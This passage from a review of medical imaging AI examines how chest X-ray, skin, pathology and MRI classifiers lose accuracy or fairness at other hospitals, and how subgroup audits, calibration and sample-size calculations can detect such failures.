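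*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) added six newer studies of CT and MRI, with a median AUROC loss of only about 0.03. One tested a neck-fracture detector on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of uninjured patients.

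A classifier can also lose accuracy on images from its own hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, whose collection ran almost a year longer. When images from another hospital also come from a different period, the difference in time may explain part of a fall in accuracy.

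### Fixed thresholds at Stanford and in Hanoi

Zech and colleagues froze their networks but chose a new threshold for each test set, the one that gave 95% sensitivity. Choosing it requires knowing which patients have pneumonia. Chapagai and colleagues kept the NIH thresholds and found a failure with edema at Stanford. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold each time, so their test could not have detected a failure like that.

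Chapagai and colleagues tested DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for every combination of X-ray and finding. Both still ranked patients well on images from other hospitals.

| Average AUROC | NIH | Outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, findings shared with Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 |
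| Transformer, findings shared with Stanford | 0.844 | 0.803 |
| DenseNet-121, findings shared with Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, findings shared with Hanoi | 0.817 | 0.886 |

The thresholds transferred much less well. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 flagged one of the 121 edema cases, and the transformer flagged none. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%, although its AUROC for that finding was above 0.82. But the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% to 70.0% at Stanford, and its sensitivity for fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) rose from 20.2% to 44.7% in Hanoi. Lowering every threshold by the same amount would have been a poor remedy, since sensitivity for some findings was already higher than at NIH.

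Edema was more common at Stanford (17% of X-rays, compared with 2% at NIH), but a change in prevalence alone would not have changed sensitivity. Either the X-rays of edema patients must have differed between the hospitals, or people must have applied the label differently. Because the AUROC stayed fairly high, the scores of patients without edema probably fell too, much as in the example of the new scanner that lowered every score.

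Chapagai and colleagues give counts for DenseNet-121 that can be added up over all findings. The NIH column covers the half of the test patients they set aside for evaluation.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings present | 7,480 | 849 | 1,489 |
| Flagged | 3,388 | 254 | 504 |
| Missed | 4,092 | 595 | 985 |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Share of all flags that were right | 36% | 53% | 43% |

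A larger share of the network's flags were right at both outside hospitals than at NIH, but the network also missed a larger share of the findings at those hospitals. A clinician who checked only the flags would therefore have thought it more reliable there than at NIH. The comparison is rough because the Stanford labels cover only eight of the twelve findings. The higher prevalence at Stanford and the cleaner labels at both outside hospitals probably raised the share of flags that were right.

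### Heat maps as error warnings

Many systems show a heat map, or saliency map, next to each prediction. It marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the score and is meant to help clinicians notice when the network has relied on the wrong part. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps contain a usable warning of this.

For each map, they divided the chest's share of the weight by the chest's share of the image area. If the chest fills 60% of an image and receives 90% of the weight, the ratio is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has a ratio of 1. A flag based on a corner marker should have a low ratio.

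Wrong flags usually looked as plausible as right ones. For DenseNet-121, fewer than 3% of flags had a ratio below 1. The ratio distinguished right from wrong flags no better than chance at NIH and Stanford, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.49, and somewhat better than chance in Hanoi, with 0.62. The classifier's confidence, measured as the score's distance from the threshold, distinguished them better than the ratio did at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

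Chapagai and colleagues then built an error detector from the confidence measures, fitted it on NIH patients, and checked whether adding the heat-map ratio improved it. The results rule out a gain in AUROC of more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital. For DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi, adding the ratio lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector counted concentration as evidence of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct. The relationship also reversed with heat maps computed by two other methods, LIME and SHAP.

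The reversal probably comes mostly from case mix. Within a single finding, the ratio was nearly useless at both hospitals. But the networks flagged a different mix of findings in Hanoi, and those findings had different error rates and typical maps, which was enough to reverse the overall relation.

The way DenseNet-121 computes its scores helps explain why its maps add so little. The score for a finding is a constant plus the average of the full map over all positions, so the map shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed over the image. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence that usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

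Confidence was a better filter than the heat-map ratio, though it helped only modestly. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest heat-map ratios lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Heat maps improved detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUROC once Chapagai and colleagues had refitted the detector with Stanford labels. They think a hospital with such labels would do better to use them to reset its thresholds and confidence scores. They tested only one summary of each map, a ratio, and no human readers, so a radiologist might still find useful information in a map that the ratio misses. But the maps also locate findings only roughly. The hottest point on DenseNet-121's map lay inside the radiologists' outline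 of the finding in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for a single point marked by a radiologist.

### Calibration fitted at the source

If confidence is the best available warning, it matters whether it can be calibrated before a classifier moves to another hospital. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two common networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, on CheXpert, a large collection of X-rays from Stanford. They then tested both networks for pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital.

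They adjusted the networks' probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each prediction's odds by a constant T. Developers choose T so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled images. Predictions become more confident when T is below 1 and more cautious when it is above 1. For the Stanford images, T was between 0.75 and 0.82 because both networks had been too cautious there.

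| | AUROC, Stanford | AUROC, Boston | Confidence when wrong in Boston, before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, ResNet-50 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| Pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| Effusion, ResNet-50 | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| Effusion, DenseNet-121 | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

In all four settings, scaling made the networks more confident in their wrong answers. This always happens when T is below 1, because every probability moves away from 0.5 without crossing it, so the same answers stay wrong and each becomes more confident. The four increases therefore all follow from the values of T and are not four separate pieces of evidence. The extra confidence brought no benefit on the Boston data, where the calibration error hardly changed in any setting.

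This affects which cases are deferred to a clinician. Suppose a hospital defers every prediction with a confidence below 0.75, and ResNet-50 gives a wrong answer about effusion with a confidence of 0.70. A clinician sees the case. After scaling with the T of 0.746 from Stanford, the same wrong answer has a confidence of 0.757, so no clinician sees the case.

The AUROC losses, between 7.3 and 12.5 points, are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues used the same 202 Stanford images to choose the best version of each network, fit T and measure performance at the source, which tends to inflate the source results. Only seven of those images, about 3.5%, show pneumothorax.

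The labels were also produced differently. According to Chapagai and colleagues, whose Stanford test set includes these images, three radiologists agreed on their labels, whereas software extracted the Boston labels from reports. Noisier labels may therefore explain part of the loss in Boston, and cleaner ones probably explain part of the gain in Hanoi.

DenseNet-121 did better than the other network on pneumothorax at Stanford but worse in Boston. This reversal could easily be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap at both hospitals and there were only seven cases at Stanford. If it is real, a developer who chose between the networks on the Stanford results would have picked the wrong one for Boston.

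Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on heat maps. DenseNet-121's map centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident and correct detections and in all eight confident false alarms. They suspect that pneumothorax at Stanford often followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side, and that the network learned the location instead of the disease. They call this evidence suggestive, but did not check how often pneumothorax was on the right. Heat maps revealed little about errors in the larger study, so the idea needs a direct test, such as comparing the network's accuracy on left-sided and right-sided cases.

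### Missed melanomas in Barcelona

A classifier for skin images failed more dangerously. In *NeuroPlast*, Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) trained a network on skin-lesion images from Vienna and applied it unchanged to images from Barcelona. Overall accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and sensitivity for melanoma fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. At those rates, the network would miss about 55 of every 100 melanomas in Vienna and 81 of every 100 in Barcelona.

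This network was weak to begin with. Vaussenat and colleagues trained it without pretraining on ordinary photographs so they could study a new component, and they say the network is unfit for clinical use. Two standard pretrained networks were more accurate in Vienna, but they did not test those in Barcelona. The 81.7% is also slightly too high, because photographs of the same lesion could appear in both the training and test sets. When all photographs of a lesion were kept in the same set, accuracy was 79.5%.

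The network's sensitivity was already poor before it fell, so the result may not apply to better networks. Overall accuracy hides the problem because two-thirds of the Vienna images show ordinary moles, of which the network recognised 95.6%. The Barcelona figures include only accuracy and sensitivity, so they do not show whether the network ranked melanomas badly or merely gave another diagnosis a slightly higher score. Better calibration might correct the second fault but not the first.

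### Classifiers that held up

A pathology system from Heidelberg had a very different result. Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026), in *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, trained it to sort brain and spinal tumours into 102 subtypes from images of stained tissue. They tested it on Heidelberg patients held out of training and on 1,796 slides from other institutions across four continents. Accuracy fell from 75% on the Heidelberg patients to 68% on the outside slides, but the system also became less confident. The share of cases in which it gave its first choice a probability above 0.5 fell from 70% to 55%, and accuracy within that group hardly changed (88% and 87%). Together, these figures divide every 100 cases as follows.

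| | Heidelberg | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, right | 62 | 48 |
| High confidence, wrong | 8 | 7 |
| Low confidence, right | 14 | 20 |
| Low confidence, wrong | 16 | 25 |

Errors rose from 24 to 32, and the entire increase was in low-confidence cases. If a hospital sent those cases to a pathologist, the pathologist would have more work, but there would be no more silent failures than in Heidelberg. For human oversight, this is close to the best possible result from a classifier that has lost accuracy.

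Several features of the evaluation probably helped. The labels at every hospital came from a molecular test that measures chemical marks on the tumour's DNA, so differences between pathologists could not distort them. The main comparison leaves out tumours for which the molecular test gave an uncertain result. The mix of tumour types at the other hospitals was also close to Heidelberg's, so prevalence shift was small.

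The shared labels cannot be the whole explanation, though. Jin and colleagues ran the system on another 3,110 slides for which they had only pathologists' diagnoses. It made high-confidence predictions for about half of them, and 85.6% of those predictions were correct.

Results for prostate MRI are more mixed. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a system trained on 18,471 scans and tested on three outside groups of patients. Its AUROCs of 0.84, 0.86 and 0.89 suggest that it ranked patients well in all three. Researchers also compared it with radiologists in two screening groups, using a threshold chosen for high specificity. In one, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the other, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists and reduced unnecessary biopsies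 by more than 19%.

A hospital could not have predicted from the AUROCs alone which of these outcomes it would get. The difference may not be due to the system alone, because each comparison also depends on the radiologists. A program can reduce biopsies less when the radiologists are cautious.

Researchers often recommend training on data from many hospitals, and Suleman and colleagues found smaller losses where developers had done so. The accuracy of one classifier of bone metastases, which used data from five hospitals, fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. For a detector of multiple sclerosis lesions, AUROC on outside data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 when its developers added artificially generated lesions to the training data. Yet the Heidelberg system learned its tumour subtypes from one hospital's patients, and the network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals learned to exploit the difference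 between them. Adding hospitals should help most when they have about the same rate of the disease and label it in the same way.

No study has varied these features one at a time, so it is uncertain which matters most. The clearest difference between the Heidelberg result and the chest X-ray results is how researchers determined the correct diagnosis. A biopsy or molecular test result means much the same thing everywhere, while a label extracted from a radiologist's report depends on how radiologists at that hospital write.

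### Several changes at once

A test on images from another hospital measures the combined effect of all the differences between two sets of patients, and the sets in the study by Chapagai and colleagues differed in many ways.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what labelled the X-rays | Software reading reports | Three or five radiologists | Five radiologists |
| X-rays taken from front to back | 38% | 84% | None |
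| Median age | 48 | 62 | 52 |
| X-rays with an enlarged heart | 2% | 31% | 10% |

The Stanford figures for age and direction come from only 202 of the 720 X-rays, and the Hanoi figure for age from 468 of 3,000. Any of these differences, or the scanners, could have contributed to the edema result. A hospital needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy, and finding it would take an experiment that changes one thing and holds the rest constant, as Zech and colleagues did with prevalence and Huang and colleagues did with the green dot.

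Label differences are a particular problem because they can look like a change in the classifier. Software labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used at NIH or in Indiana. Some of the classifier's apparent errors on another hospital's X-rays may reflect different definitions of pneumonia. Having one group of experts relabel a sample from each hospital would show how many.

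Public datasets also don't fully match the images a classifier would receive in a hospital. The Hanoi set contains only adults X-rayed from back to front, and an emergency department could not limit itself to such images. Researchers also prepare the files themselves. Chapagai and colleagues converted the Hanoi images from the hospitals' original format and reduced them to 256 shades of grey. A hospital's own software might do this differently, which would change the scores.

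The studies also reuse the same few image collections. Zech, Chapagai and Huang all used NIH images, and Chapagai and Zhang both used Stanford images. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence about hospitals in general than it would be if each had used different images.

Even a perfect result on images from other hospitals would not rule out a shortcut that also works there. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of pneumothorax show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube. It would then do well at any hospital where doctors treat patients before taking the X-ray, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. To find this problem, a hospital would have to test the classifier separately on patients without a tube.

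## Audits of errors by patient group and by image type

In a subgroup audit, the auditor divides the test patients into groups and calculates the error rates for each group. For example, the auditor might test a classifier separately on patients without a chest tube.

Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier, and 1,000 of their patients have the disease. The table shows how many of them it flags.

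| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 360 of 400 (90%) | 225 of 250 (90%) | 585 of 650 (90%) |
| 60 and over | 270 of 300 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 290 of 350 (83%) |
| All ages | 630 of 700 (90%) | 245 of 300 (82%) | 875 of 1,000 (88%) |

Overall sensitivity is 88%. It is 90% and 82% at the two hospitals, and 90% and 83% in the two age groups. The classifier misses 30 of the 50 older patients at Hospital B, but an auditor will notice this only by dividing the patients by both hospital and age. A clinician there who has heard the 88% figure has no reason to look again at an older patient whom the classifier did not flag.

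Pooling data from two hospitals can also create a gap between patient groups that exists at neither hospital. Suppose the classifier raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients at Hospital A and 30% at Hospital B, in every patient group. If one group has 80% of its healthy patients at Hospital A and another has 20%, their pooled false-alarm rates are 14% and 26%.

### Which groups to compare

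Audits usually start with demographic groups such as age, sex and race, but many evaluations don't compare groups at all. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of FDA-approved devices in which fewer than 19% had results by age group and fewer than 4% had information on race or ethnicity. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reports that 11 of 78 fetal ultrasound studies compared groups of mothers, and five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points.

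Images can also be grouped by how they were taken. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports mostly small gaps by age, sex and race for a brain-MRI model. The main exceptions were gaps between scanner makers on two types of scan. Most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens scanners.

A third way is to group patients by disease subtype. Muthyala and colleagues tested classifiers on calcifications, nodules and masses in chest X-rays, and found that AUROC differed by as much as 0.243 between small and large lesions of the same kind. Half of the nodules covered less than about 0.2% of the image, so a classifier's overall result for "nodule" depends heavily on how many large ones the test set contains. Public datasets rarely record lesion size. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied how such unrecorded subgroups, known as hidden stratification,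 affect classifiers.

### 3,456 networks from one hospital's X-rays

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston X-ray collection, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training algorithms, 12 settings and three random starts. Three tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, and the fourth was to recognise X-rays with no finding. They counted the errors that could leave a sick patient untreated, which were missed disease in the first three tasks and sick patients called healthy in the fourth.

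With standard training, the gap in error rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. Some of the other training algorithms gave more weight to particular groups, and some penalised a network if its features revealed the patient's group. On new Boston patients, several of these algorithms closed the gaps with little loss of AUROC. For the "no finding" task, though, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

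Yang and colleagues then ran the networks on X-rays from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, they checked whether the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between Boston and the other collections was 0.98. For gaps by combined sex and race in detecting pneumothorax, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 pairs and positive but below 0.5 in three more. Overall AUROC, by contrast, transferred well in every pair. A hospital can therefore learn something about a network's general quality from tests done elsewhere, but much less about which of its own patients the network will fail.

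A network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy about equally often there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap between the sexes.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a network before using it at other hospitals. Choosing the one whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps there than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the source hospital.

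The age results need some caution because the main outside test merged five collections. The NIH supplied roughly 40% of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of the images of patients over 80, so part of an age gap in the merged set could be a gap between hospitals. Yang and colleagues also chose thresholds separately for each dataset, and a single fixed threshold may produce different gaps.

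### One threshold for every group

Much of the concern about these gaps began when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models misclassified sick patients as healthy more often if they were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, reproduced the difference between racial groups on Boston X-rays but found no significant difference in AUROC. A classifier can give one group lower scores than another without ranking the patients within that group any less accurately, as in the earlier example of a scanner that lowered every score.

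In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern is general. They trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each of 13 findings on each of nine frozen encoders, and gave each classifier one threshold for all patients. Then they compared racial groups within each hospital.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
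| With a significant race gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| With a significant race gap in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap, false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the hospitals' data, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant race gap in AUROC. Those gaps may have come from differences between the hospitals, since all the Hispanic patients and most of the Black patients were from Boston and most of the Asian patients were from Stanford.

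A group with fewer false alarms may also have more missed findings, so an audit that counts only false alarms can make classifiers seem to serve that group better than they do. Among Boston patients under 40, the classifiers raised false alarms on a median of 13 of 100 Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding, compared with 28 of 100 for White patients. But they detected the finding in a median of only 50 of 100 Hispanic patients' X-rays that showed it, compared with 70 of 100 for White patients.

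The test for AUROC gaps could have missed moderate differences between groups, so the absence of significant gaps is weaker evidence of equal performance than the table suggests. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the test by adding noise to one group's scores. It detected the resulting gap only 25% of the time when the median gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. The sensitivity comparison has the same problem, because sensitivity is calculated only from X-rays that show a finding, and these are far fewer than the X-rays that lack it.

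For age, by contrast, 64 of the 117 classifiers had a significant AUROC gap within hospitals, meaning that they ranked patients less well in some age groups than in others. A separate threshold for each group could reduce a gap that comes only from shifted scores, but it cannot fix poor ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds. A hospital would need to set them using its own labelled patients, because the corrections in Yang's study transferred poorly. Letting the classifier abstain is not a substitute, because abstention can widen the gaps between groups.

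### Skin tone

There is less evidence on skin tone. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found only three that focused on fairness. One of them, by Benčević and colleagues, tested a program that outlines skin lesions. Its outlines overlapped less with the reference outlines on dark skin (0.744 out of 1) than on light skin (0.904).

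Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight classifiers of malignant lesions and found no significant difference between skin types. But only 689 of their 5,000 test images showed the two darkest of the six skin types, and their test would usually have missed an AUROC gap below about 0.07. Outlining a lesion is also a different task from judging whether it is malignant. Together, the results show a serious problem in one program but don't establish how common it is in classifiers.

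### Foundation models

Several recent studies have tested whether building classifiers on foundation encoders narrows the gaps between patient groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of building a classifier on the features of one frozen encoder. The most elaborate had the highest AUROC for all eight labels tested, but it narrowed the group gaps for some labels and widened them for others.

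Gupta and colleagues also measured how well the features predicted a patient's race. Features from the encoder's early layers predicted it least well but led to some of the largest gaps. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found larger gaps in networks whose features better predicted demographics, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations for which they give figures. The results can both be right, because Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues compared AUROCs. At the least, a developer can't assume that a classifier is fair just because its features are poor predictors of race.

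*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports that one model had an F1 score of 71.1% for young men and 52.0% for young women. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, so it depends on how common the disease is in each group. Some of the 19-point gap may therefore reflect disease frequency, and Sutariya and Petersen advise against comparing groups on measures like this.

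Two other studies report progress on outside data. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining on artificial X-rays hardly changed the gap between patient groups at the source hospital but reduced it by an average of 16% elsewhere, so an audit at the source alone would have found almost no improvement. *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports smaller sex and age gaps, and better results on outside data, when developers aligned a model's features with human knowledge, though too much alignment reduced the benefit.

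### Why one group has more errors

The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap, and four causes can produce similar error rates.

| Possible cause | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | The gap shrinks when researchers remove the cue from the same images |
| Too few training images of the group | The gap shrinks as developers add more of them |
| Biased labels | The gap changes when experts relabel every group's images by one standard |
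| Harder cases | Expert readers also do worse on the group, and the gap shrinks among patients with similar disease and the same type of image |

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tested the shortcut explanation by rotating, stretching, shrinking and warping chest X-rays before training. The networks then learned less about patients' demographics, and gaps in error rate fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, as expected if shortcuts caused part of the gaps. But these distortions also affect everything else a network learns from an image, so the test does not isolate the effect of shortcuts.

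Lotfinia and colleagues found little sign that the encoder's training data caused the racial gap in false alarms. The median gap was 9.6 per 100 X-rays with encoders they had pretrained on equal numbers from each racial group, and 9.3 with an untrained encoder. They trained the final classifiers on the ordinary, unbalanced mix of patients, so underrepresentation at that stage remains a possible cause.

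Biased labels are particularly hard to detect. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) shows that their effect depends on whether a network can tell the groups apart. Suppose patients with a certain kind of image have a 60% chance of disease, but doctors have overlooked a quarter of the disease in group B, so only 45% of its patients with such images are labelled "disease". A network that can recognise group B learns a score of 0.45 for these patients and 0.60 for everyone else with such images. At a threshold of 0.50, it flags everyone else but misses group B. If the network can't tell the groups apart and they are equally large, it learns a score of about 0.53 for both and flags both.

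Jones and colleagues tested this by relabelling 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. Networks could identify sex, race and age from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 0.92 or more, and on these images accuracy generally fell much more for the mislabelled group than for the other. When networks could identify the groups less well, as with men and women in retinal photographs (AUROC 0.64), accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. With more mislabelling, accuracy could fall equally for both of these groups, and an auditor who looked only for gaps between groups would miss the drop.

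These results were measured against clean labels, which a hospital may not have. If a hospital's doctors have overlooked the same disease in group B, an audit there will count the classifier's misses as correct answers.

The experiment also complicates the shortcut explanation. Jones and colleagues found that networks trained on biased labels learned to encode the patient's group, while networks trained on the original labels showed no clear sign of doing so. So when a patient's race can be predicted from a network's features, biased labels may be the reason.

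Differences in case mix can explain some gaps entirely. In Lotfinia's study, 59 of the 117 classifiers had a significant AUROC gap within hospitals between patients with different types of health insurance. Patients on Medicare, the American programme mainly for people over 65, are much older than the others. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, none of the 59 gaps remained significant. This comparison used smaller groups, which made gaps harder to detect, but the gap in false alarms, which was easier to measure, also shrank.

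Some differences between patient groups do not need to be removed. For example, it is reasonable for a breast cancer classifier to take sex into account. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) recommends drawing a diagram of how a patient's group affects the image and the label, and asking an expert which of those paths a classifier may fairly use.

### Groups that nobody recorded

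An auditor can compare only the groups in the records. Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *DuetMoE* that similar group averages can hide large differences among the patients within each group. Bissoto and colleagues looked for groups missing from the records. They trained a classifier on Stanford X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, passed each image through a general-purpose encoder, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the X-rays into 15 groups, each with similar features and classifier scores. The sorting needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could apply it to new patients.

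Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these 15 groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. Three of the 15 illustrate why the range was so wide.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| A5, images with high scores | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A0, mostly men with a high body-mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
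| A14, tubes and other devices, otherwise unexplained | 91% | 15% | 98% | 0.82 |

The range partly comes from the method. Because the algorithm used the classifier's scores, it put high-scoring images together in A5, and almost any group of high-scoring images will have high sensitivity and low specificity. Sorting by score also lowers the AUROC within a group because it narrows the score differences between diseased and healthy patients.

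Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients like those in A0 to a specialist, because the classifier misses nine in ten of their enlarged hearts. Judging by their figures, this would probably help less than it seems, because enlarged hearts are uncommon in A0. At the rates in the table, a specialist who reread 100 unflagged X-rays from the group would find about seven enlarged hearts, compared with about nine in 100 unflagged X-rays from the whole test set. Low sensitivity in a group therefore doesn't show that its unflagged patients are at unusual risk.

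A test with artificially created groups gives better evidence for the method. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag to some X-rays and bright vertical lines to others, using each mark more often when the patient was diseased. An auditor who knew about only one of the marks would have missed the largest gap, much as in the table of two hospitals and two age groups. The algorithm separated all four combinations of marks without being given information about either mark. On the real X-rays, it also found a group in which many patients had pacemakers and on which the classifier did badly.

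### Nearest neighbours in feature space

CANDOR, a method by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, defines an unreliable region by each image's position in an encoder's feature space. It starts with an X-ray that shows a finding, such as pneumothorax. The researchers draw two equally large sets of X-rays from the same hospital and view, one with the finding (positives) and one without (negatives). In each set, they find the five X-rays whose features are most similar to those of the first X-ray and average their similarities. If the average is higher for the negatives, the first X-ray is called discordant. In one example, the average was 0.495 for the negatives and 0.290 for the positives.

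The discordance rate is the share of X-rays with the finding that are discordant. If an encoder's features contained no information about the finding, swapping equally large sets of positives and negatives would make no difference, so the rate would be one half. With 500 positives and 20,000 negatives, the negatives would have 40 times as many chances of including a close match, which would raise the rate. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used every available X-ray, all 11 encoders looked worse than chance, with rates of 0.73 to 0.93. With sets of equal size, the rates were 0.28 to 0.46, all better than chance.

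Linear heads trained on these encoders missed 30.1% of the discordant positives and 16.5% of the other positives. The difference was 30 percentage points for one encoder, a DenseNet-121, and less than 4 for an untrained one.

Combining encoders did not solve the problem. Of 263 X-rays that were discordant for most of the encoders, a single head missed 43% on average, and a majority vote of all 11 heads missed 42%. Flagging an X-ray whenever any head flagged it reduced the misses to 5%, but also flagged 88% of the X-rays without the finding. If a hospital buys a second classifier to check the first, both may therefore miss many of the same patients.

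CANDOR can help a hospital choose an encoder, but it does not predict which images a classifier will miss, so it can't help a clinician decide which X-rays to look at again. The heads detected about 70% of the discordant positives, and identifying a discordant positive requires already knowing that the X-ray shows the finding. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried a version that needs no diagnosis for the new patient. It treats a prediction as doubtful when the nearest training images are a mixture of positives and negatives. This version detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.87 for the classifier's ordinary confidence. It fails in the most dangerous case, when a patient has the disease but the nearest training images are all negative, because it does not treat that prediction as doubtful.

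### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a classifier flags 32 of 40 diseased patients in some group, a sensitivity of 80%. The true sensitivity could be higher or lower, because another 40 patients would give a somewhat different result. Wilson's method, which Bissoto and colleagues and Sutariya and Petersen all use, finds the range of true values p that fit the result. The limits of the 95% interval are the two solutions of

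|0.80 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 40),

which are 65% and 90%. The classifier might be missing one diseased patient in ten or one in three.

An auditor needs about 250 diseased patients to narrow the interval to about five points either side of a sensitivity of 80%. Comparing two groups takes about 290 diseased patients in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%. Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity, so the total number of patients needed can be very large. In one subset of PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, only 6.3% of cases are under 40, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a tenth of patients had the disease, an auditor would need about 40,000 patients from such a population to find 250 diseased ones under 40.

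A small sample can be enough to reveal a very large failure, though it can't show that a group is safe. For the older patients at Hospital B in the first table, 20 flagged out of 50 gives an interval of 28% to 54%, far below the 90% in every other group.

X-rays of the same patient are not independent samples, because the classifier tends to make the same mistake on each. Lotfinia and colleagues demonstrated this with a permutation test, shuffling the race labels among patients so that any remaining gap between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a "significant" gap in false alarms 52% of the time. When they resampled whole patients instead, this fell to the expected rate of 5%.

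Errors are harder to audit across intersecting groups. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 32 groups, so even 1,280 diseased patients would supply only 40 per group if spread evenly. If the true sensitivity were 80% in every group, chance alone would still make the measured sensitivities of the best and worst groups differ by about 26 percentage points on average. Testing each group separately at the usual 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 81% of the time, assuming independent tests. Correcting for multiple tests prevents most of these false alarms but also makes real gaps harder to detect.

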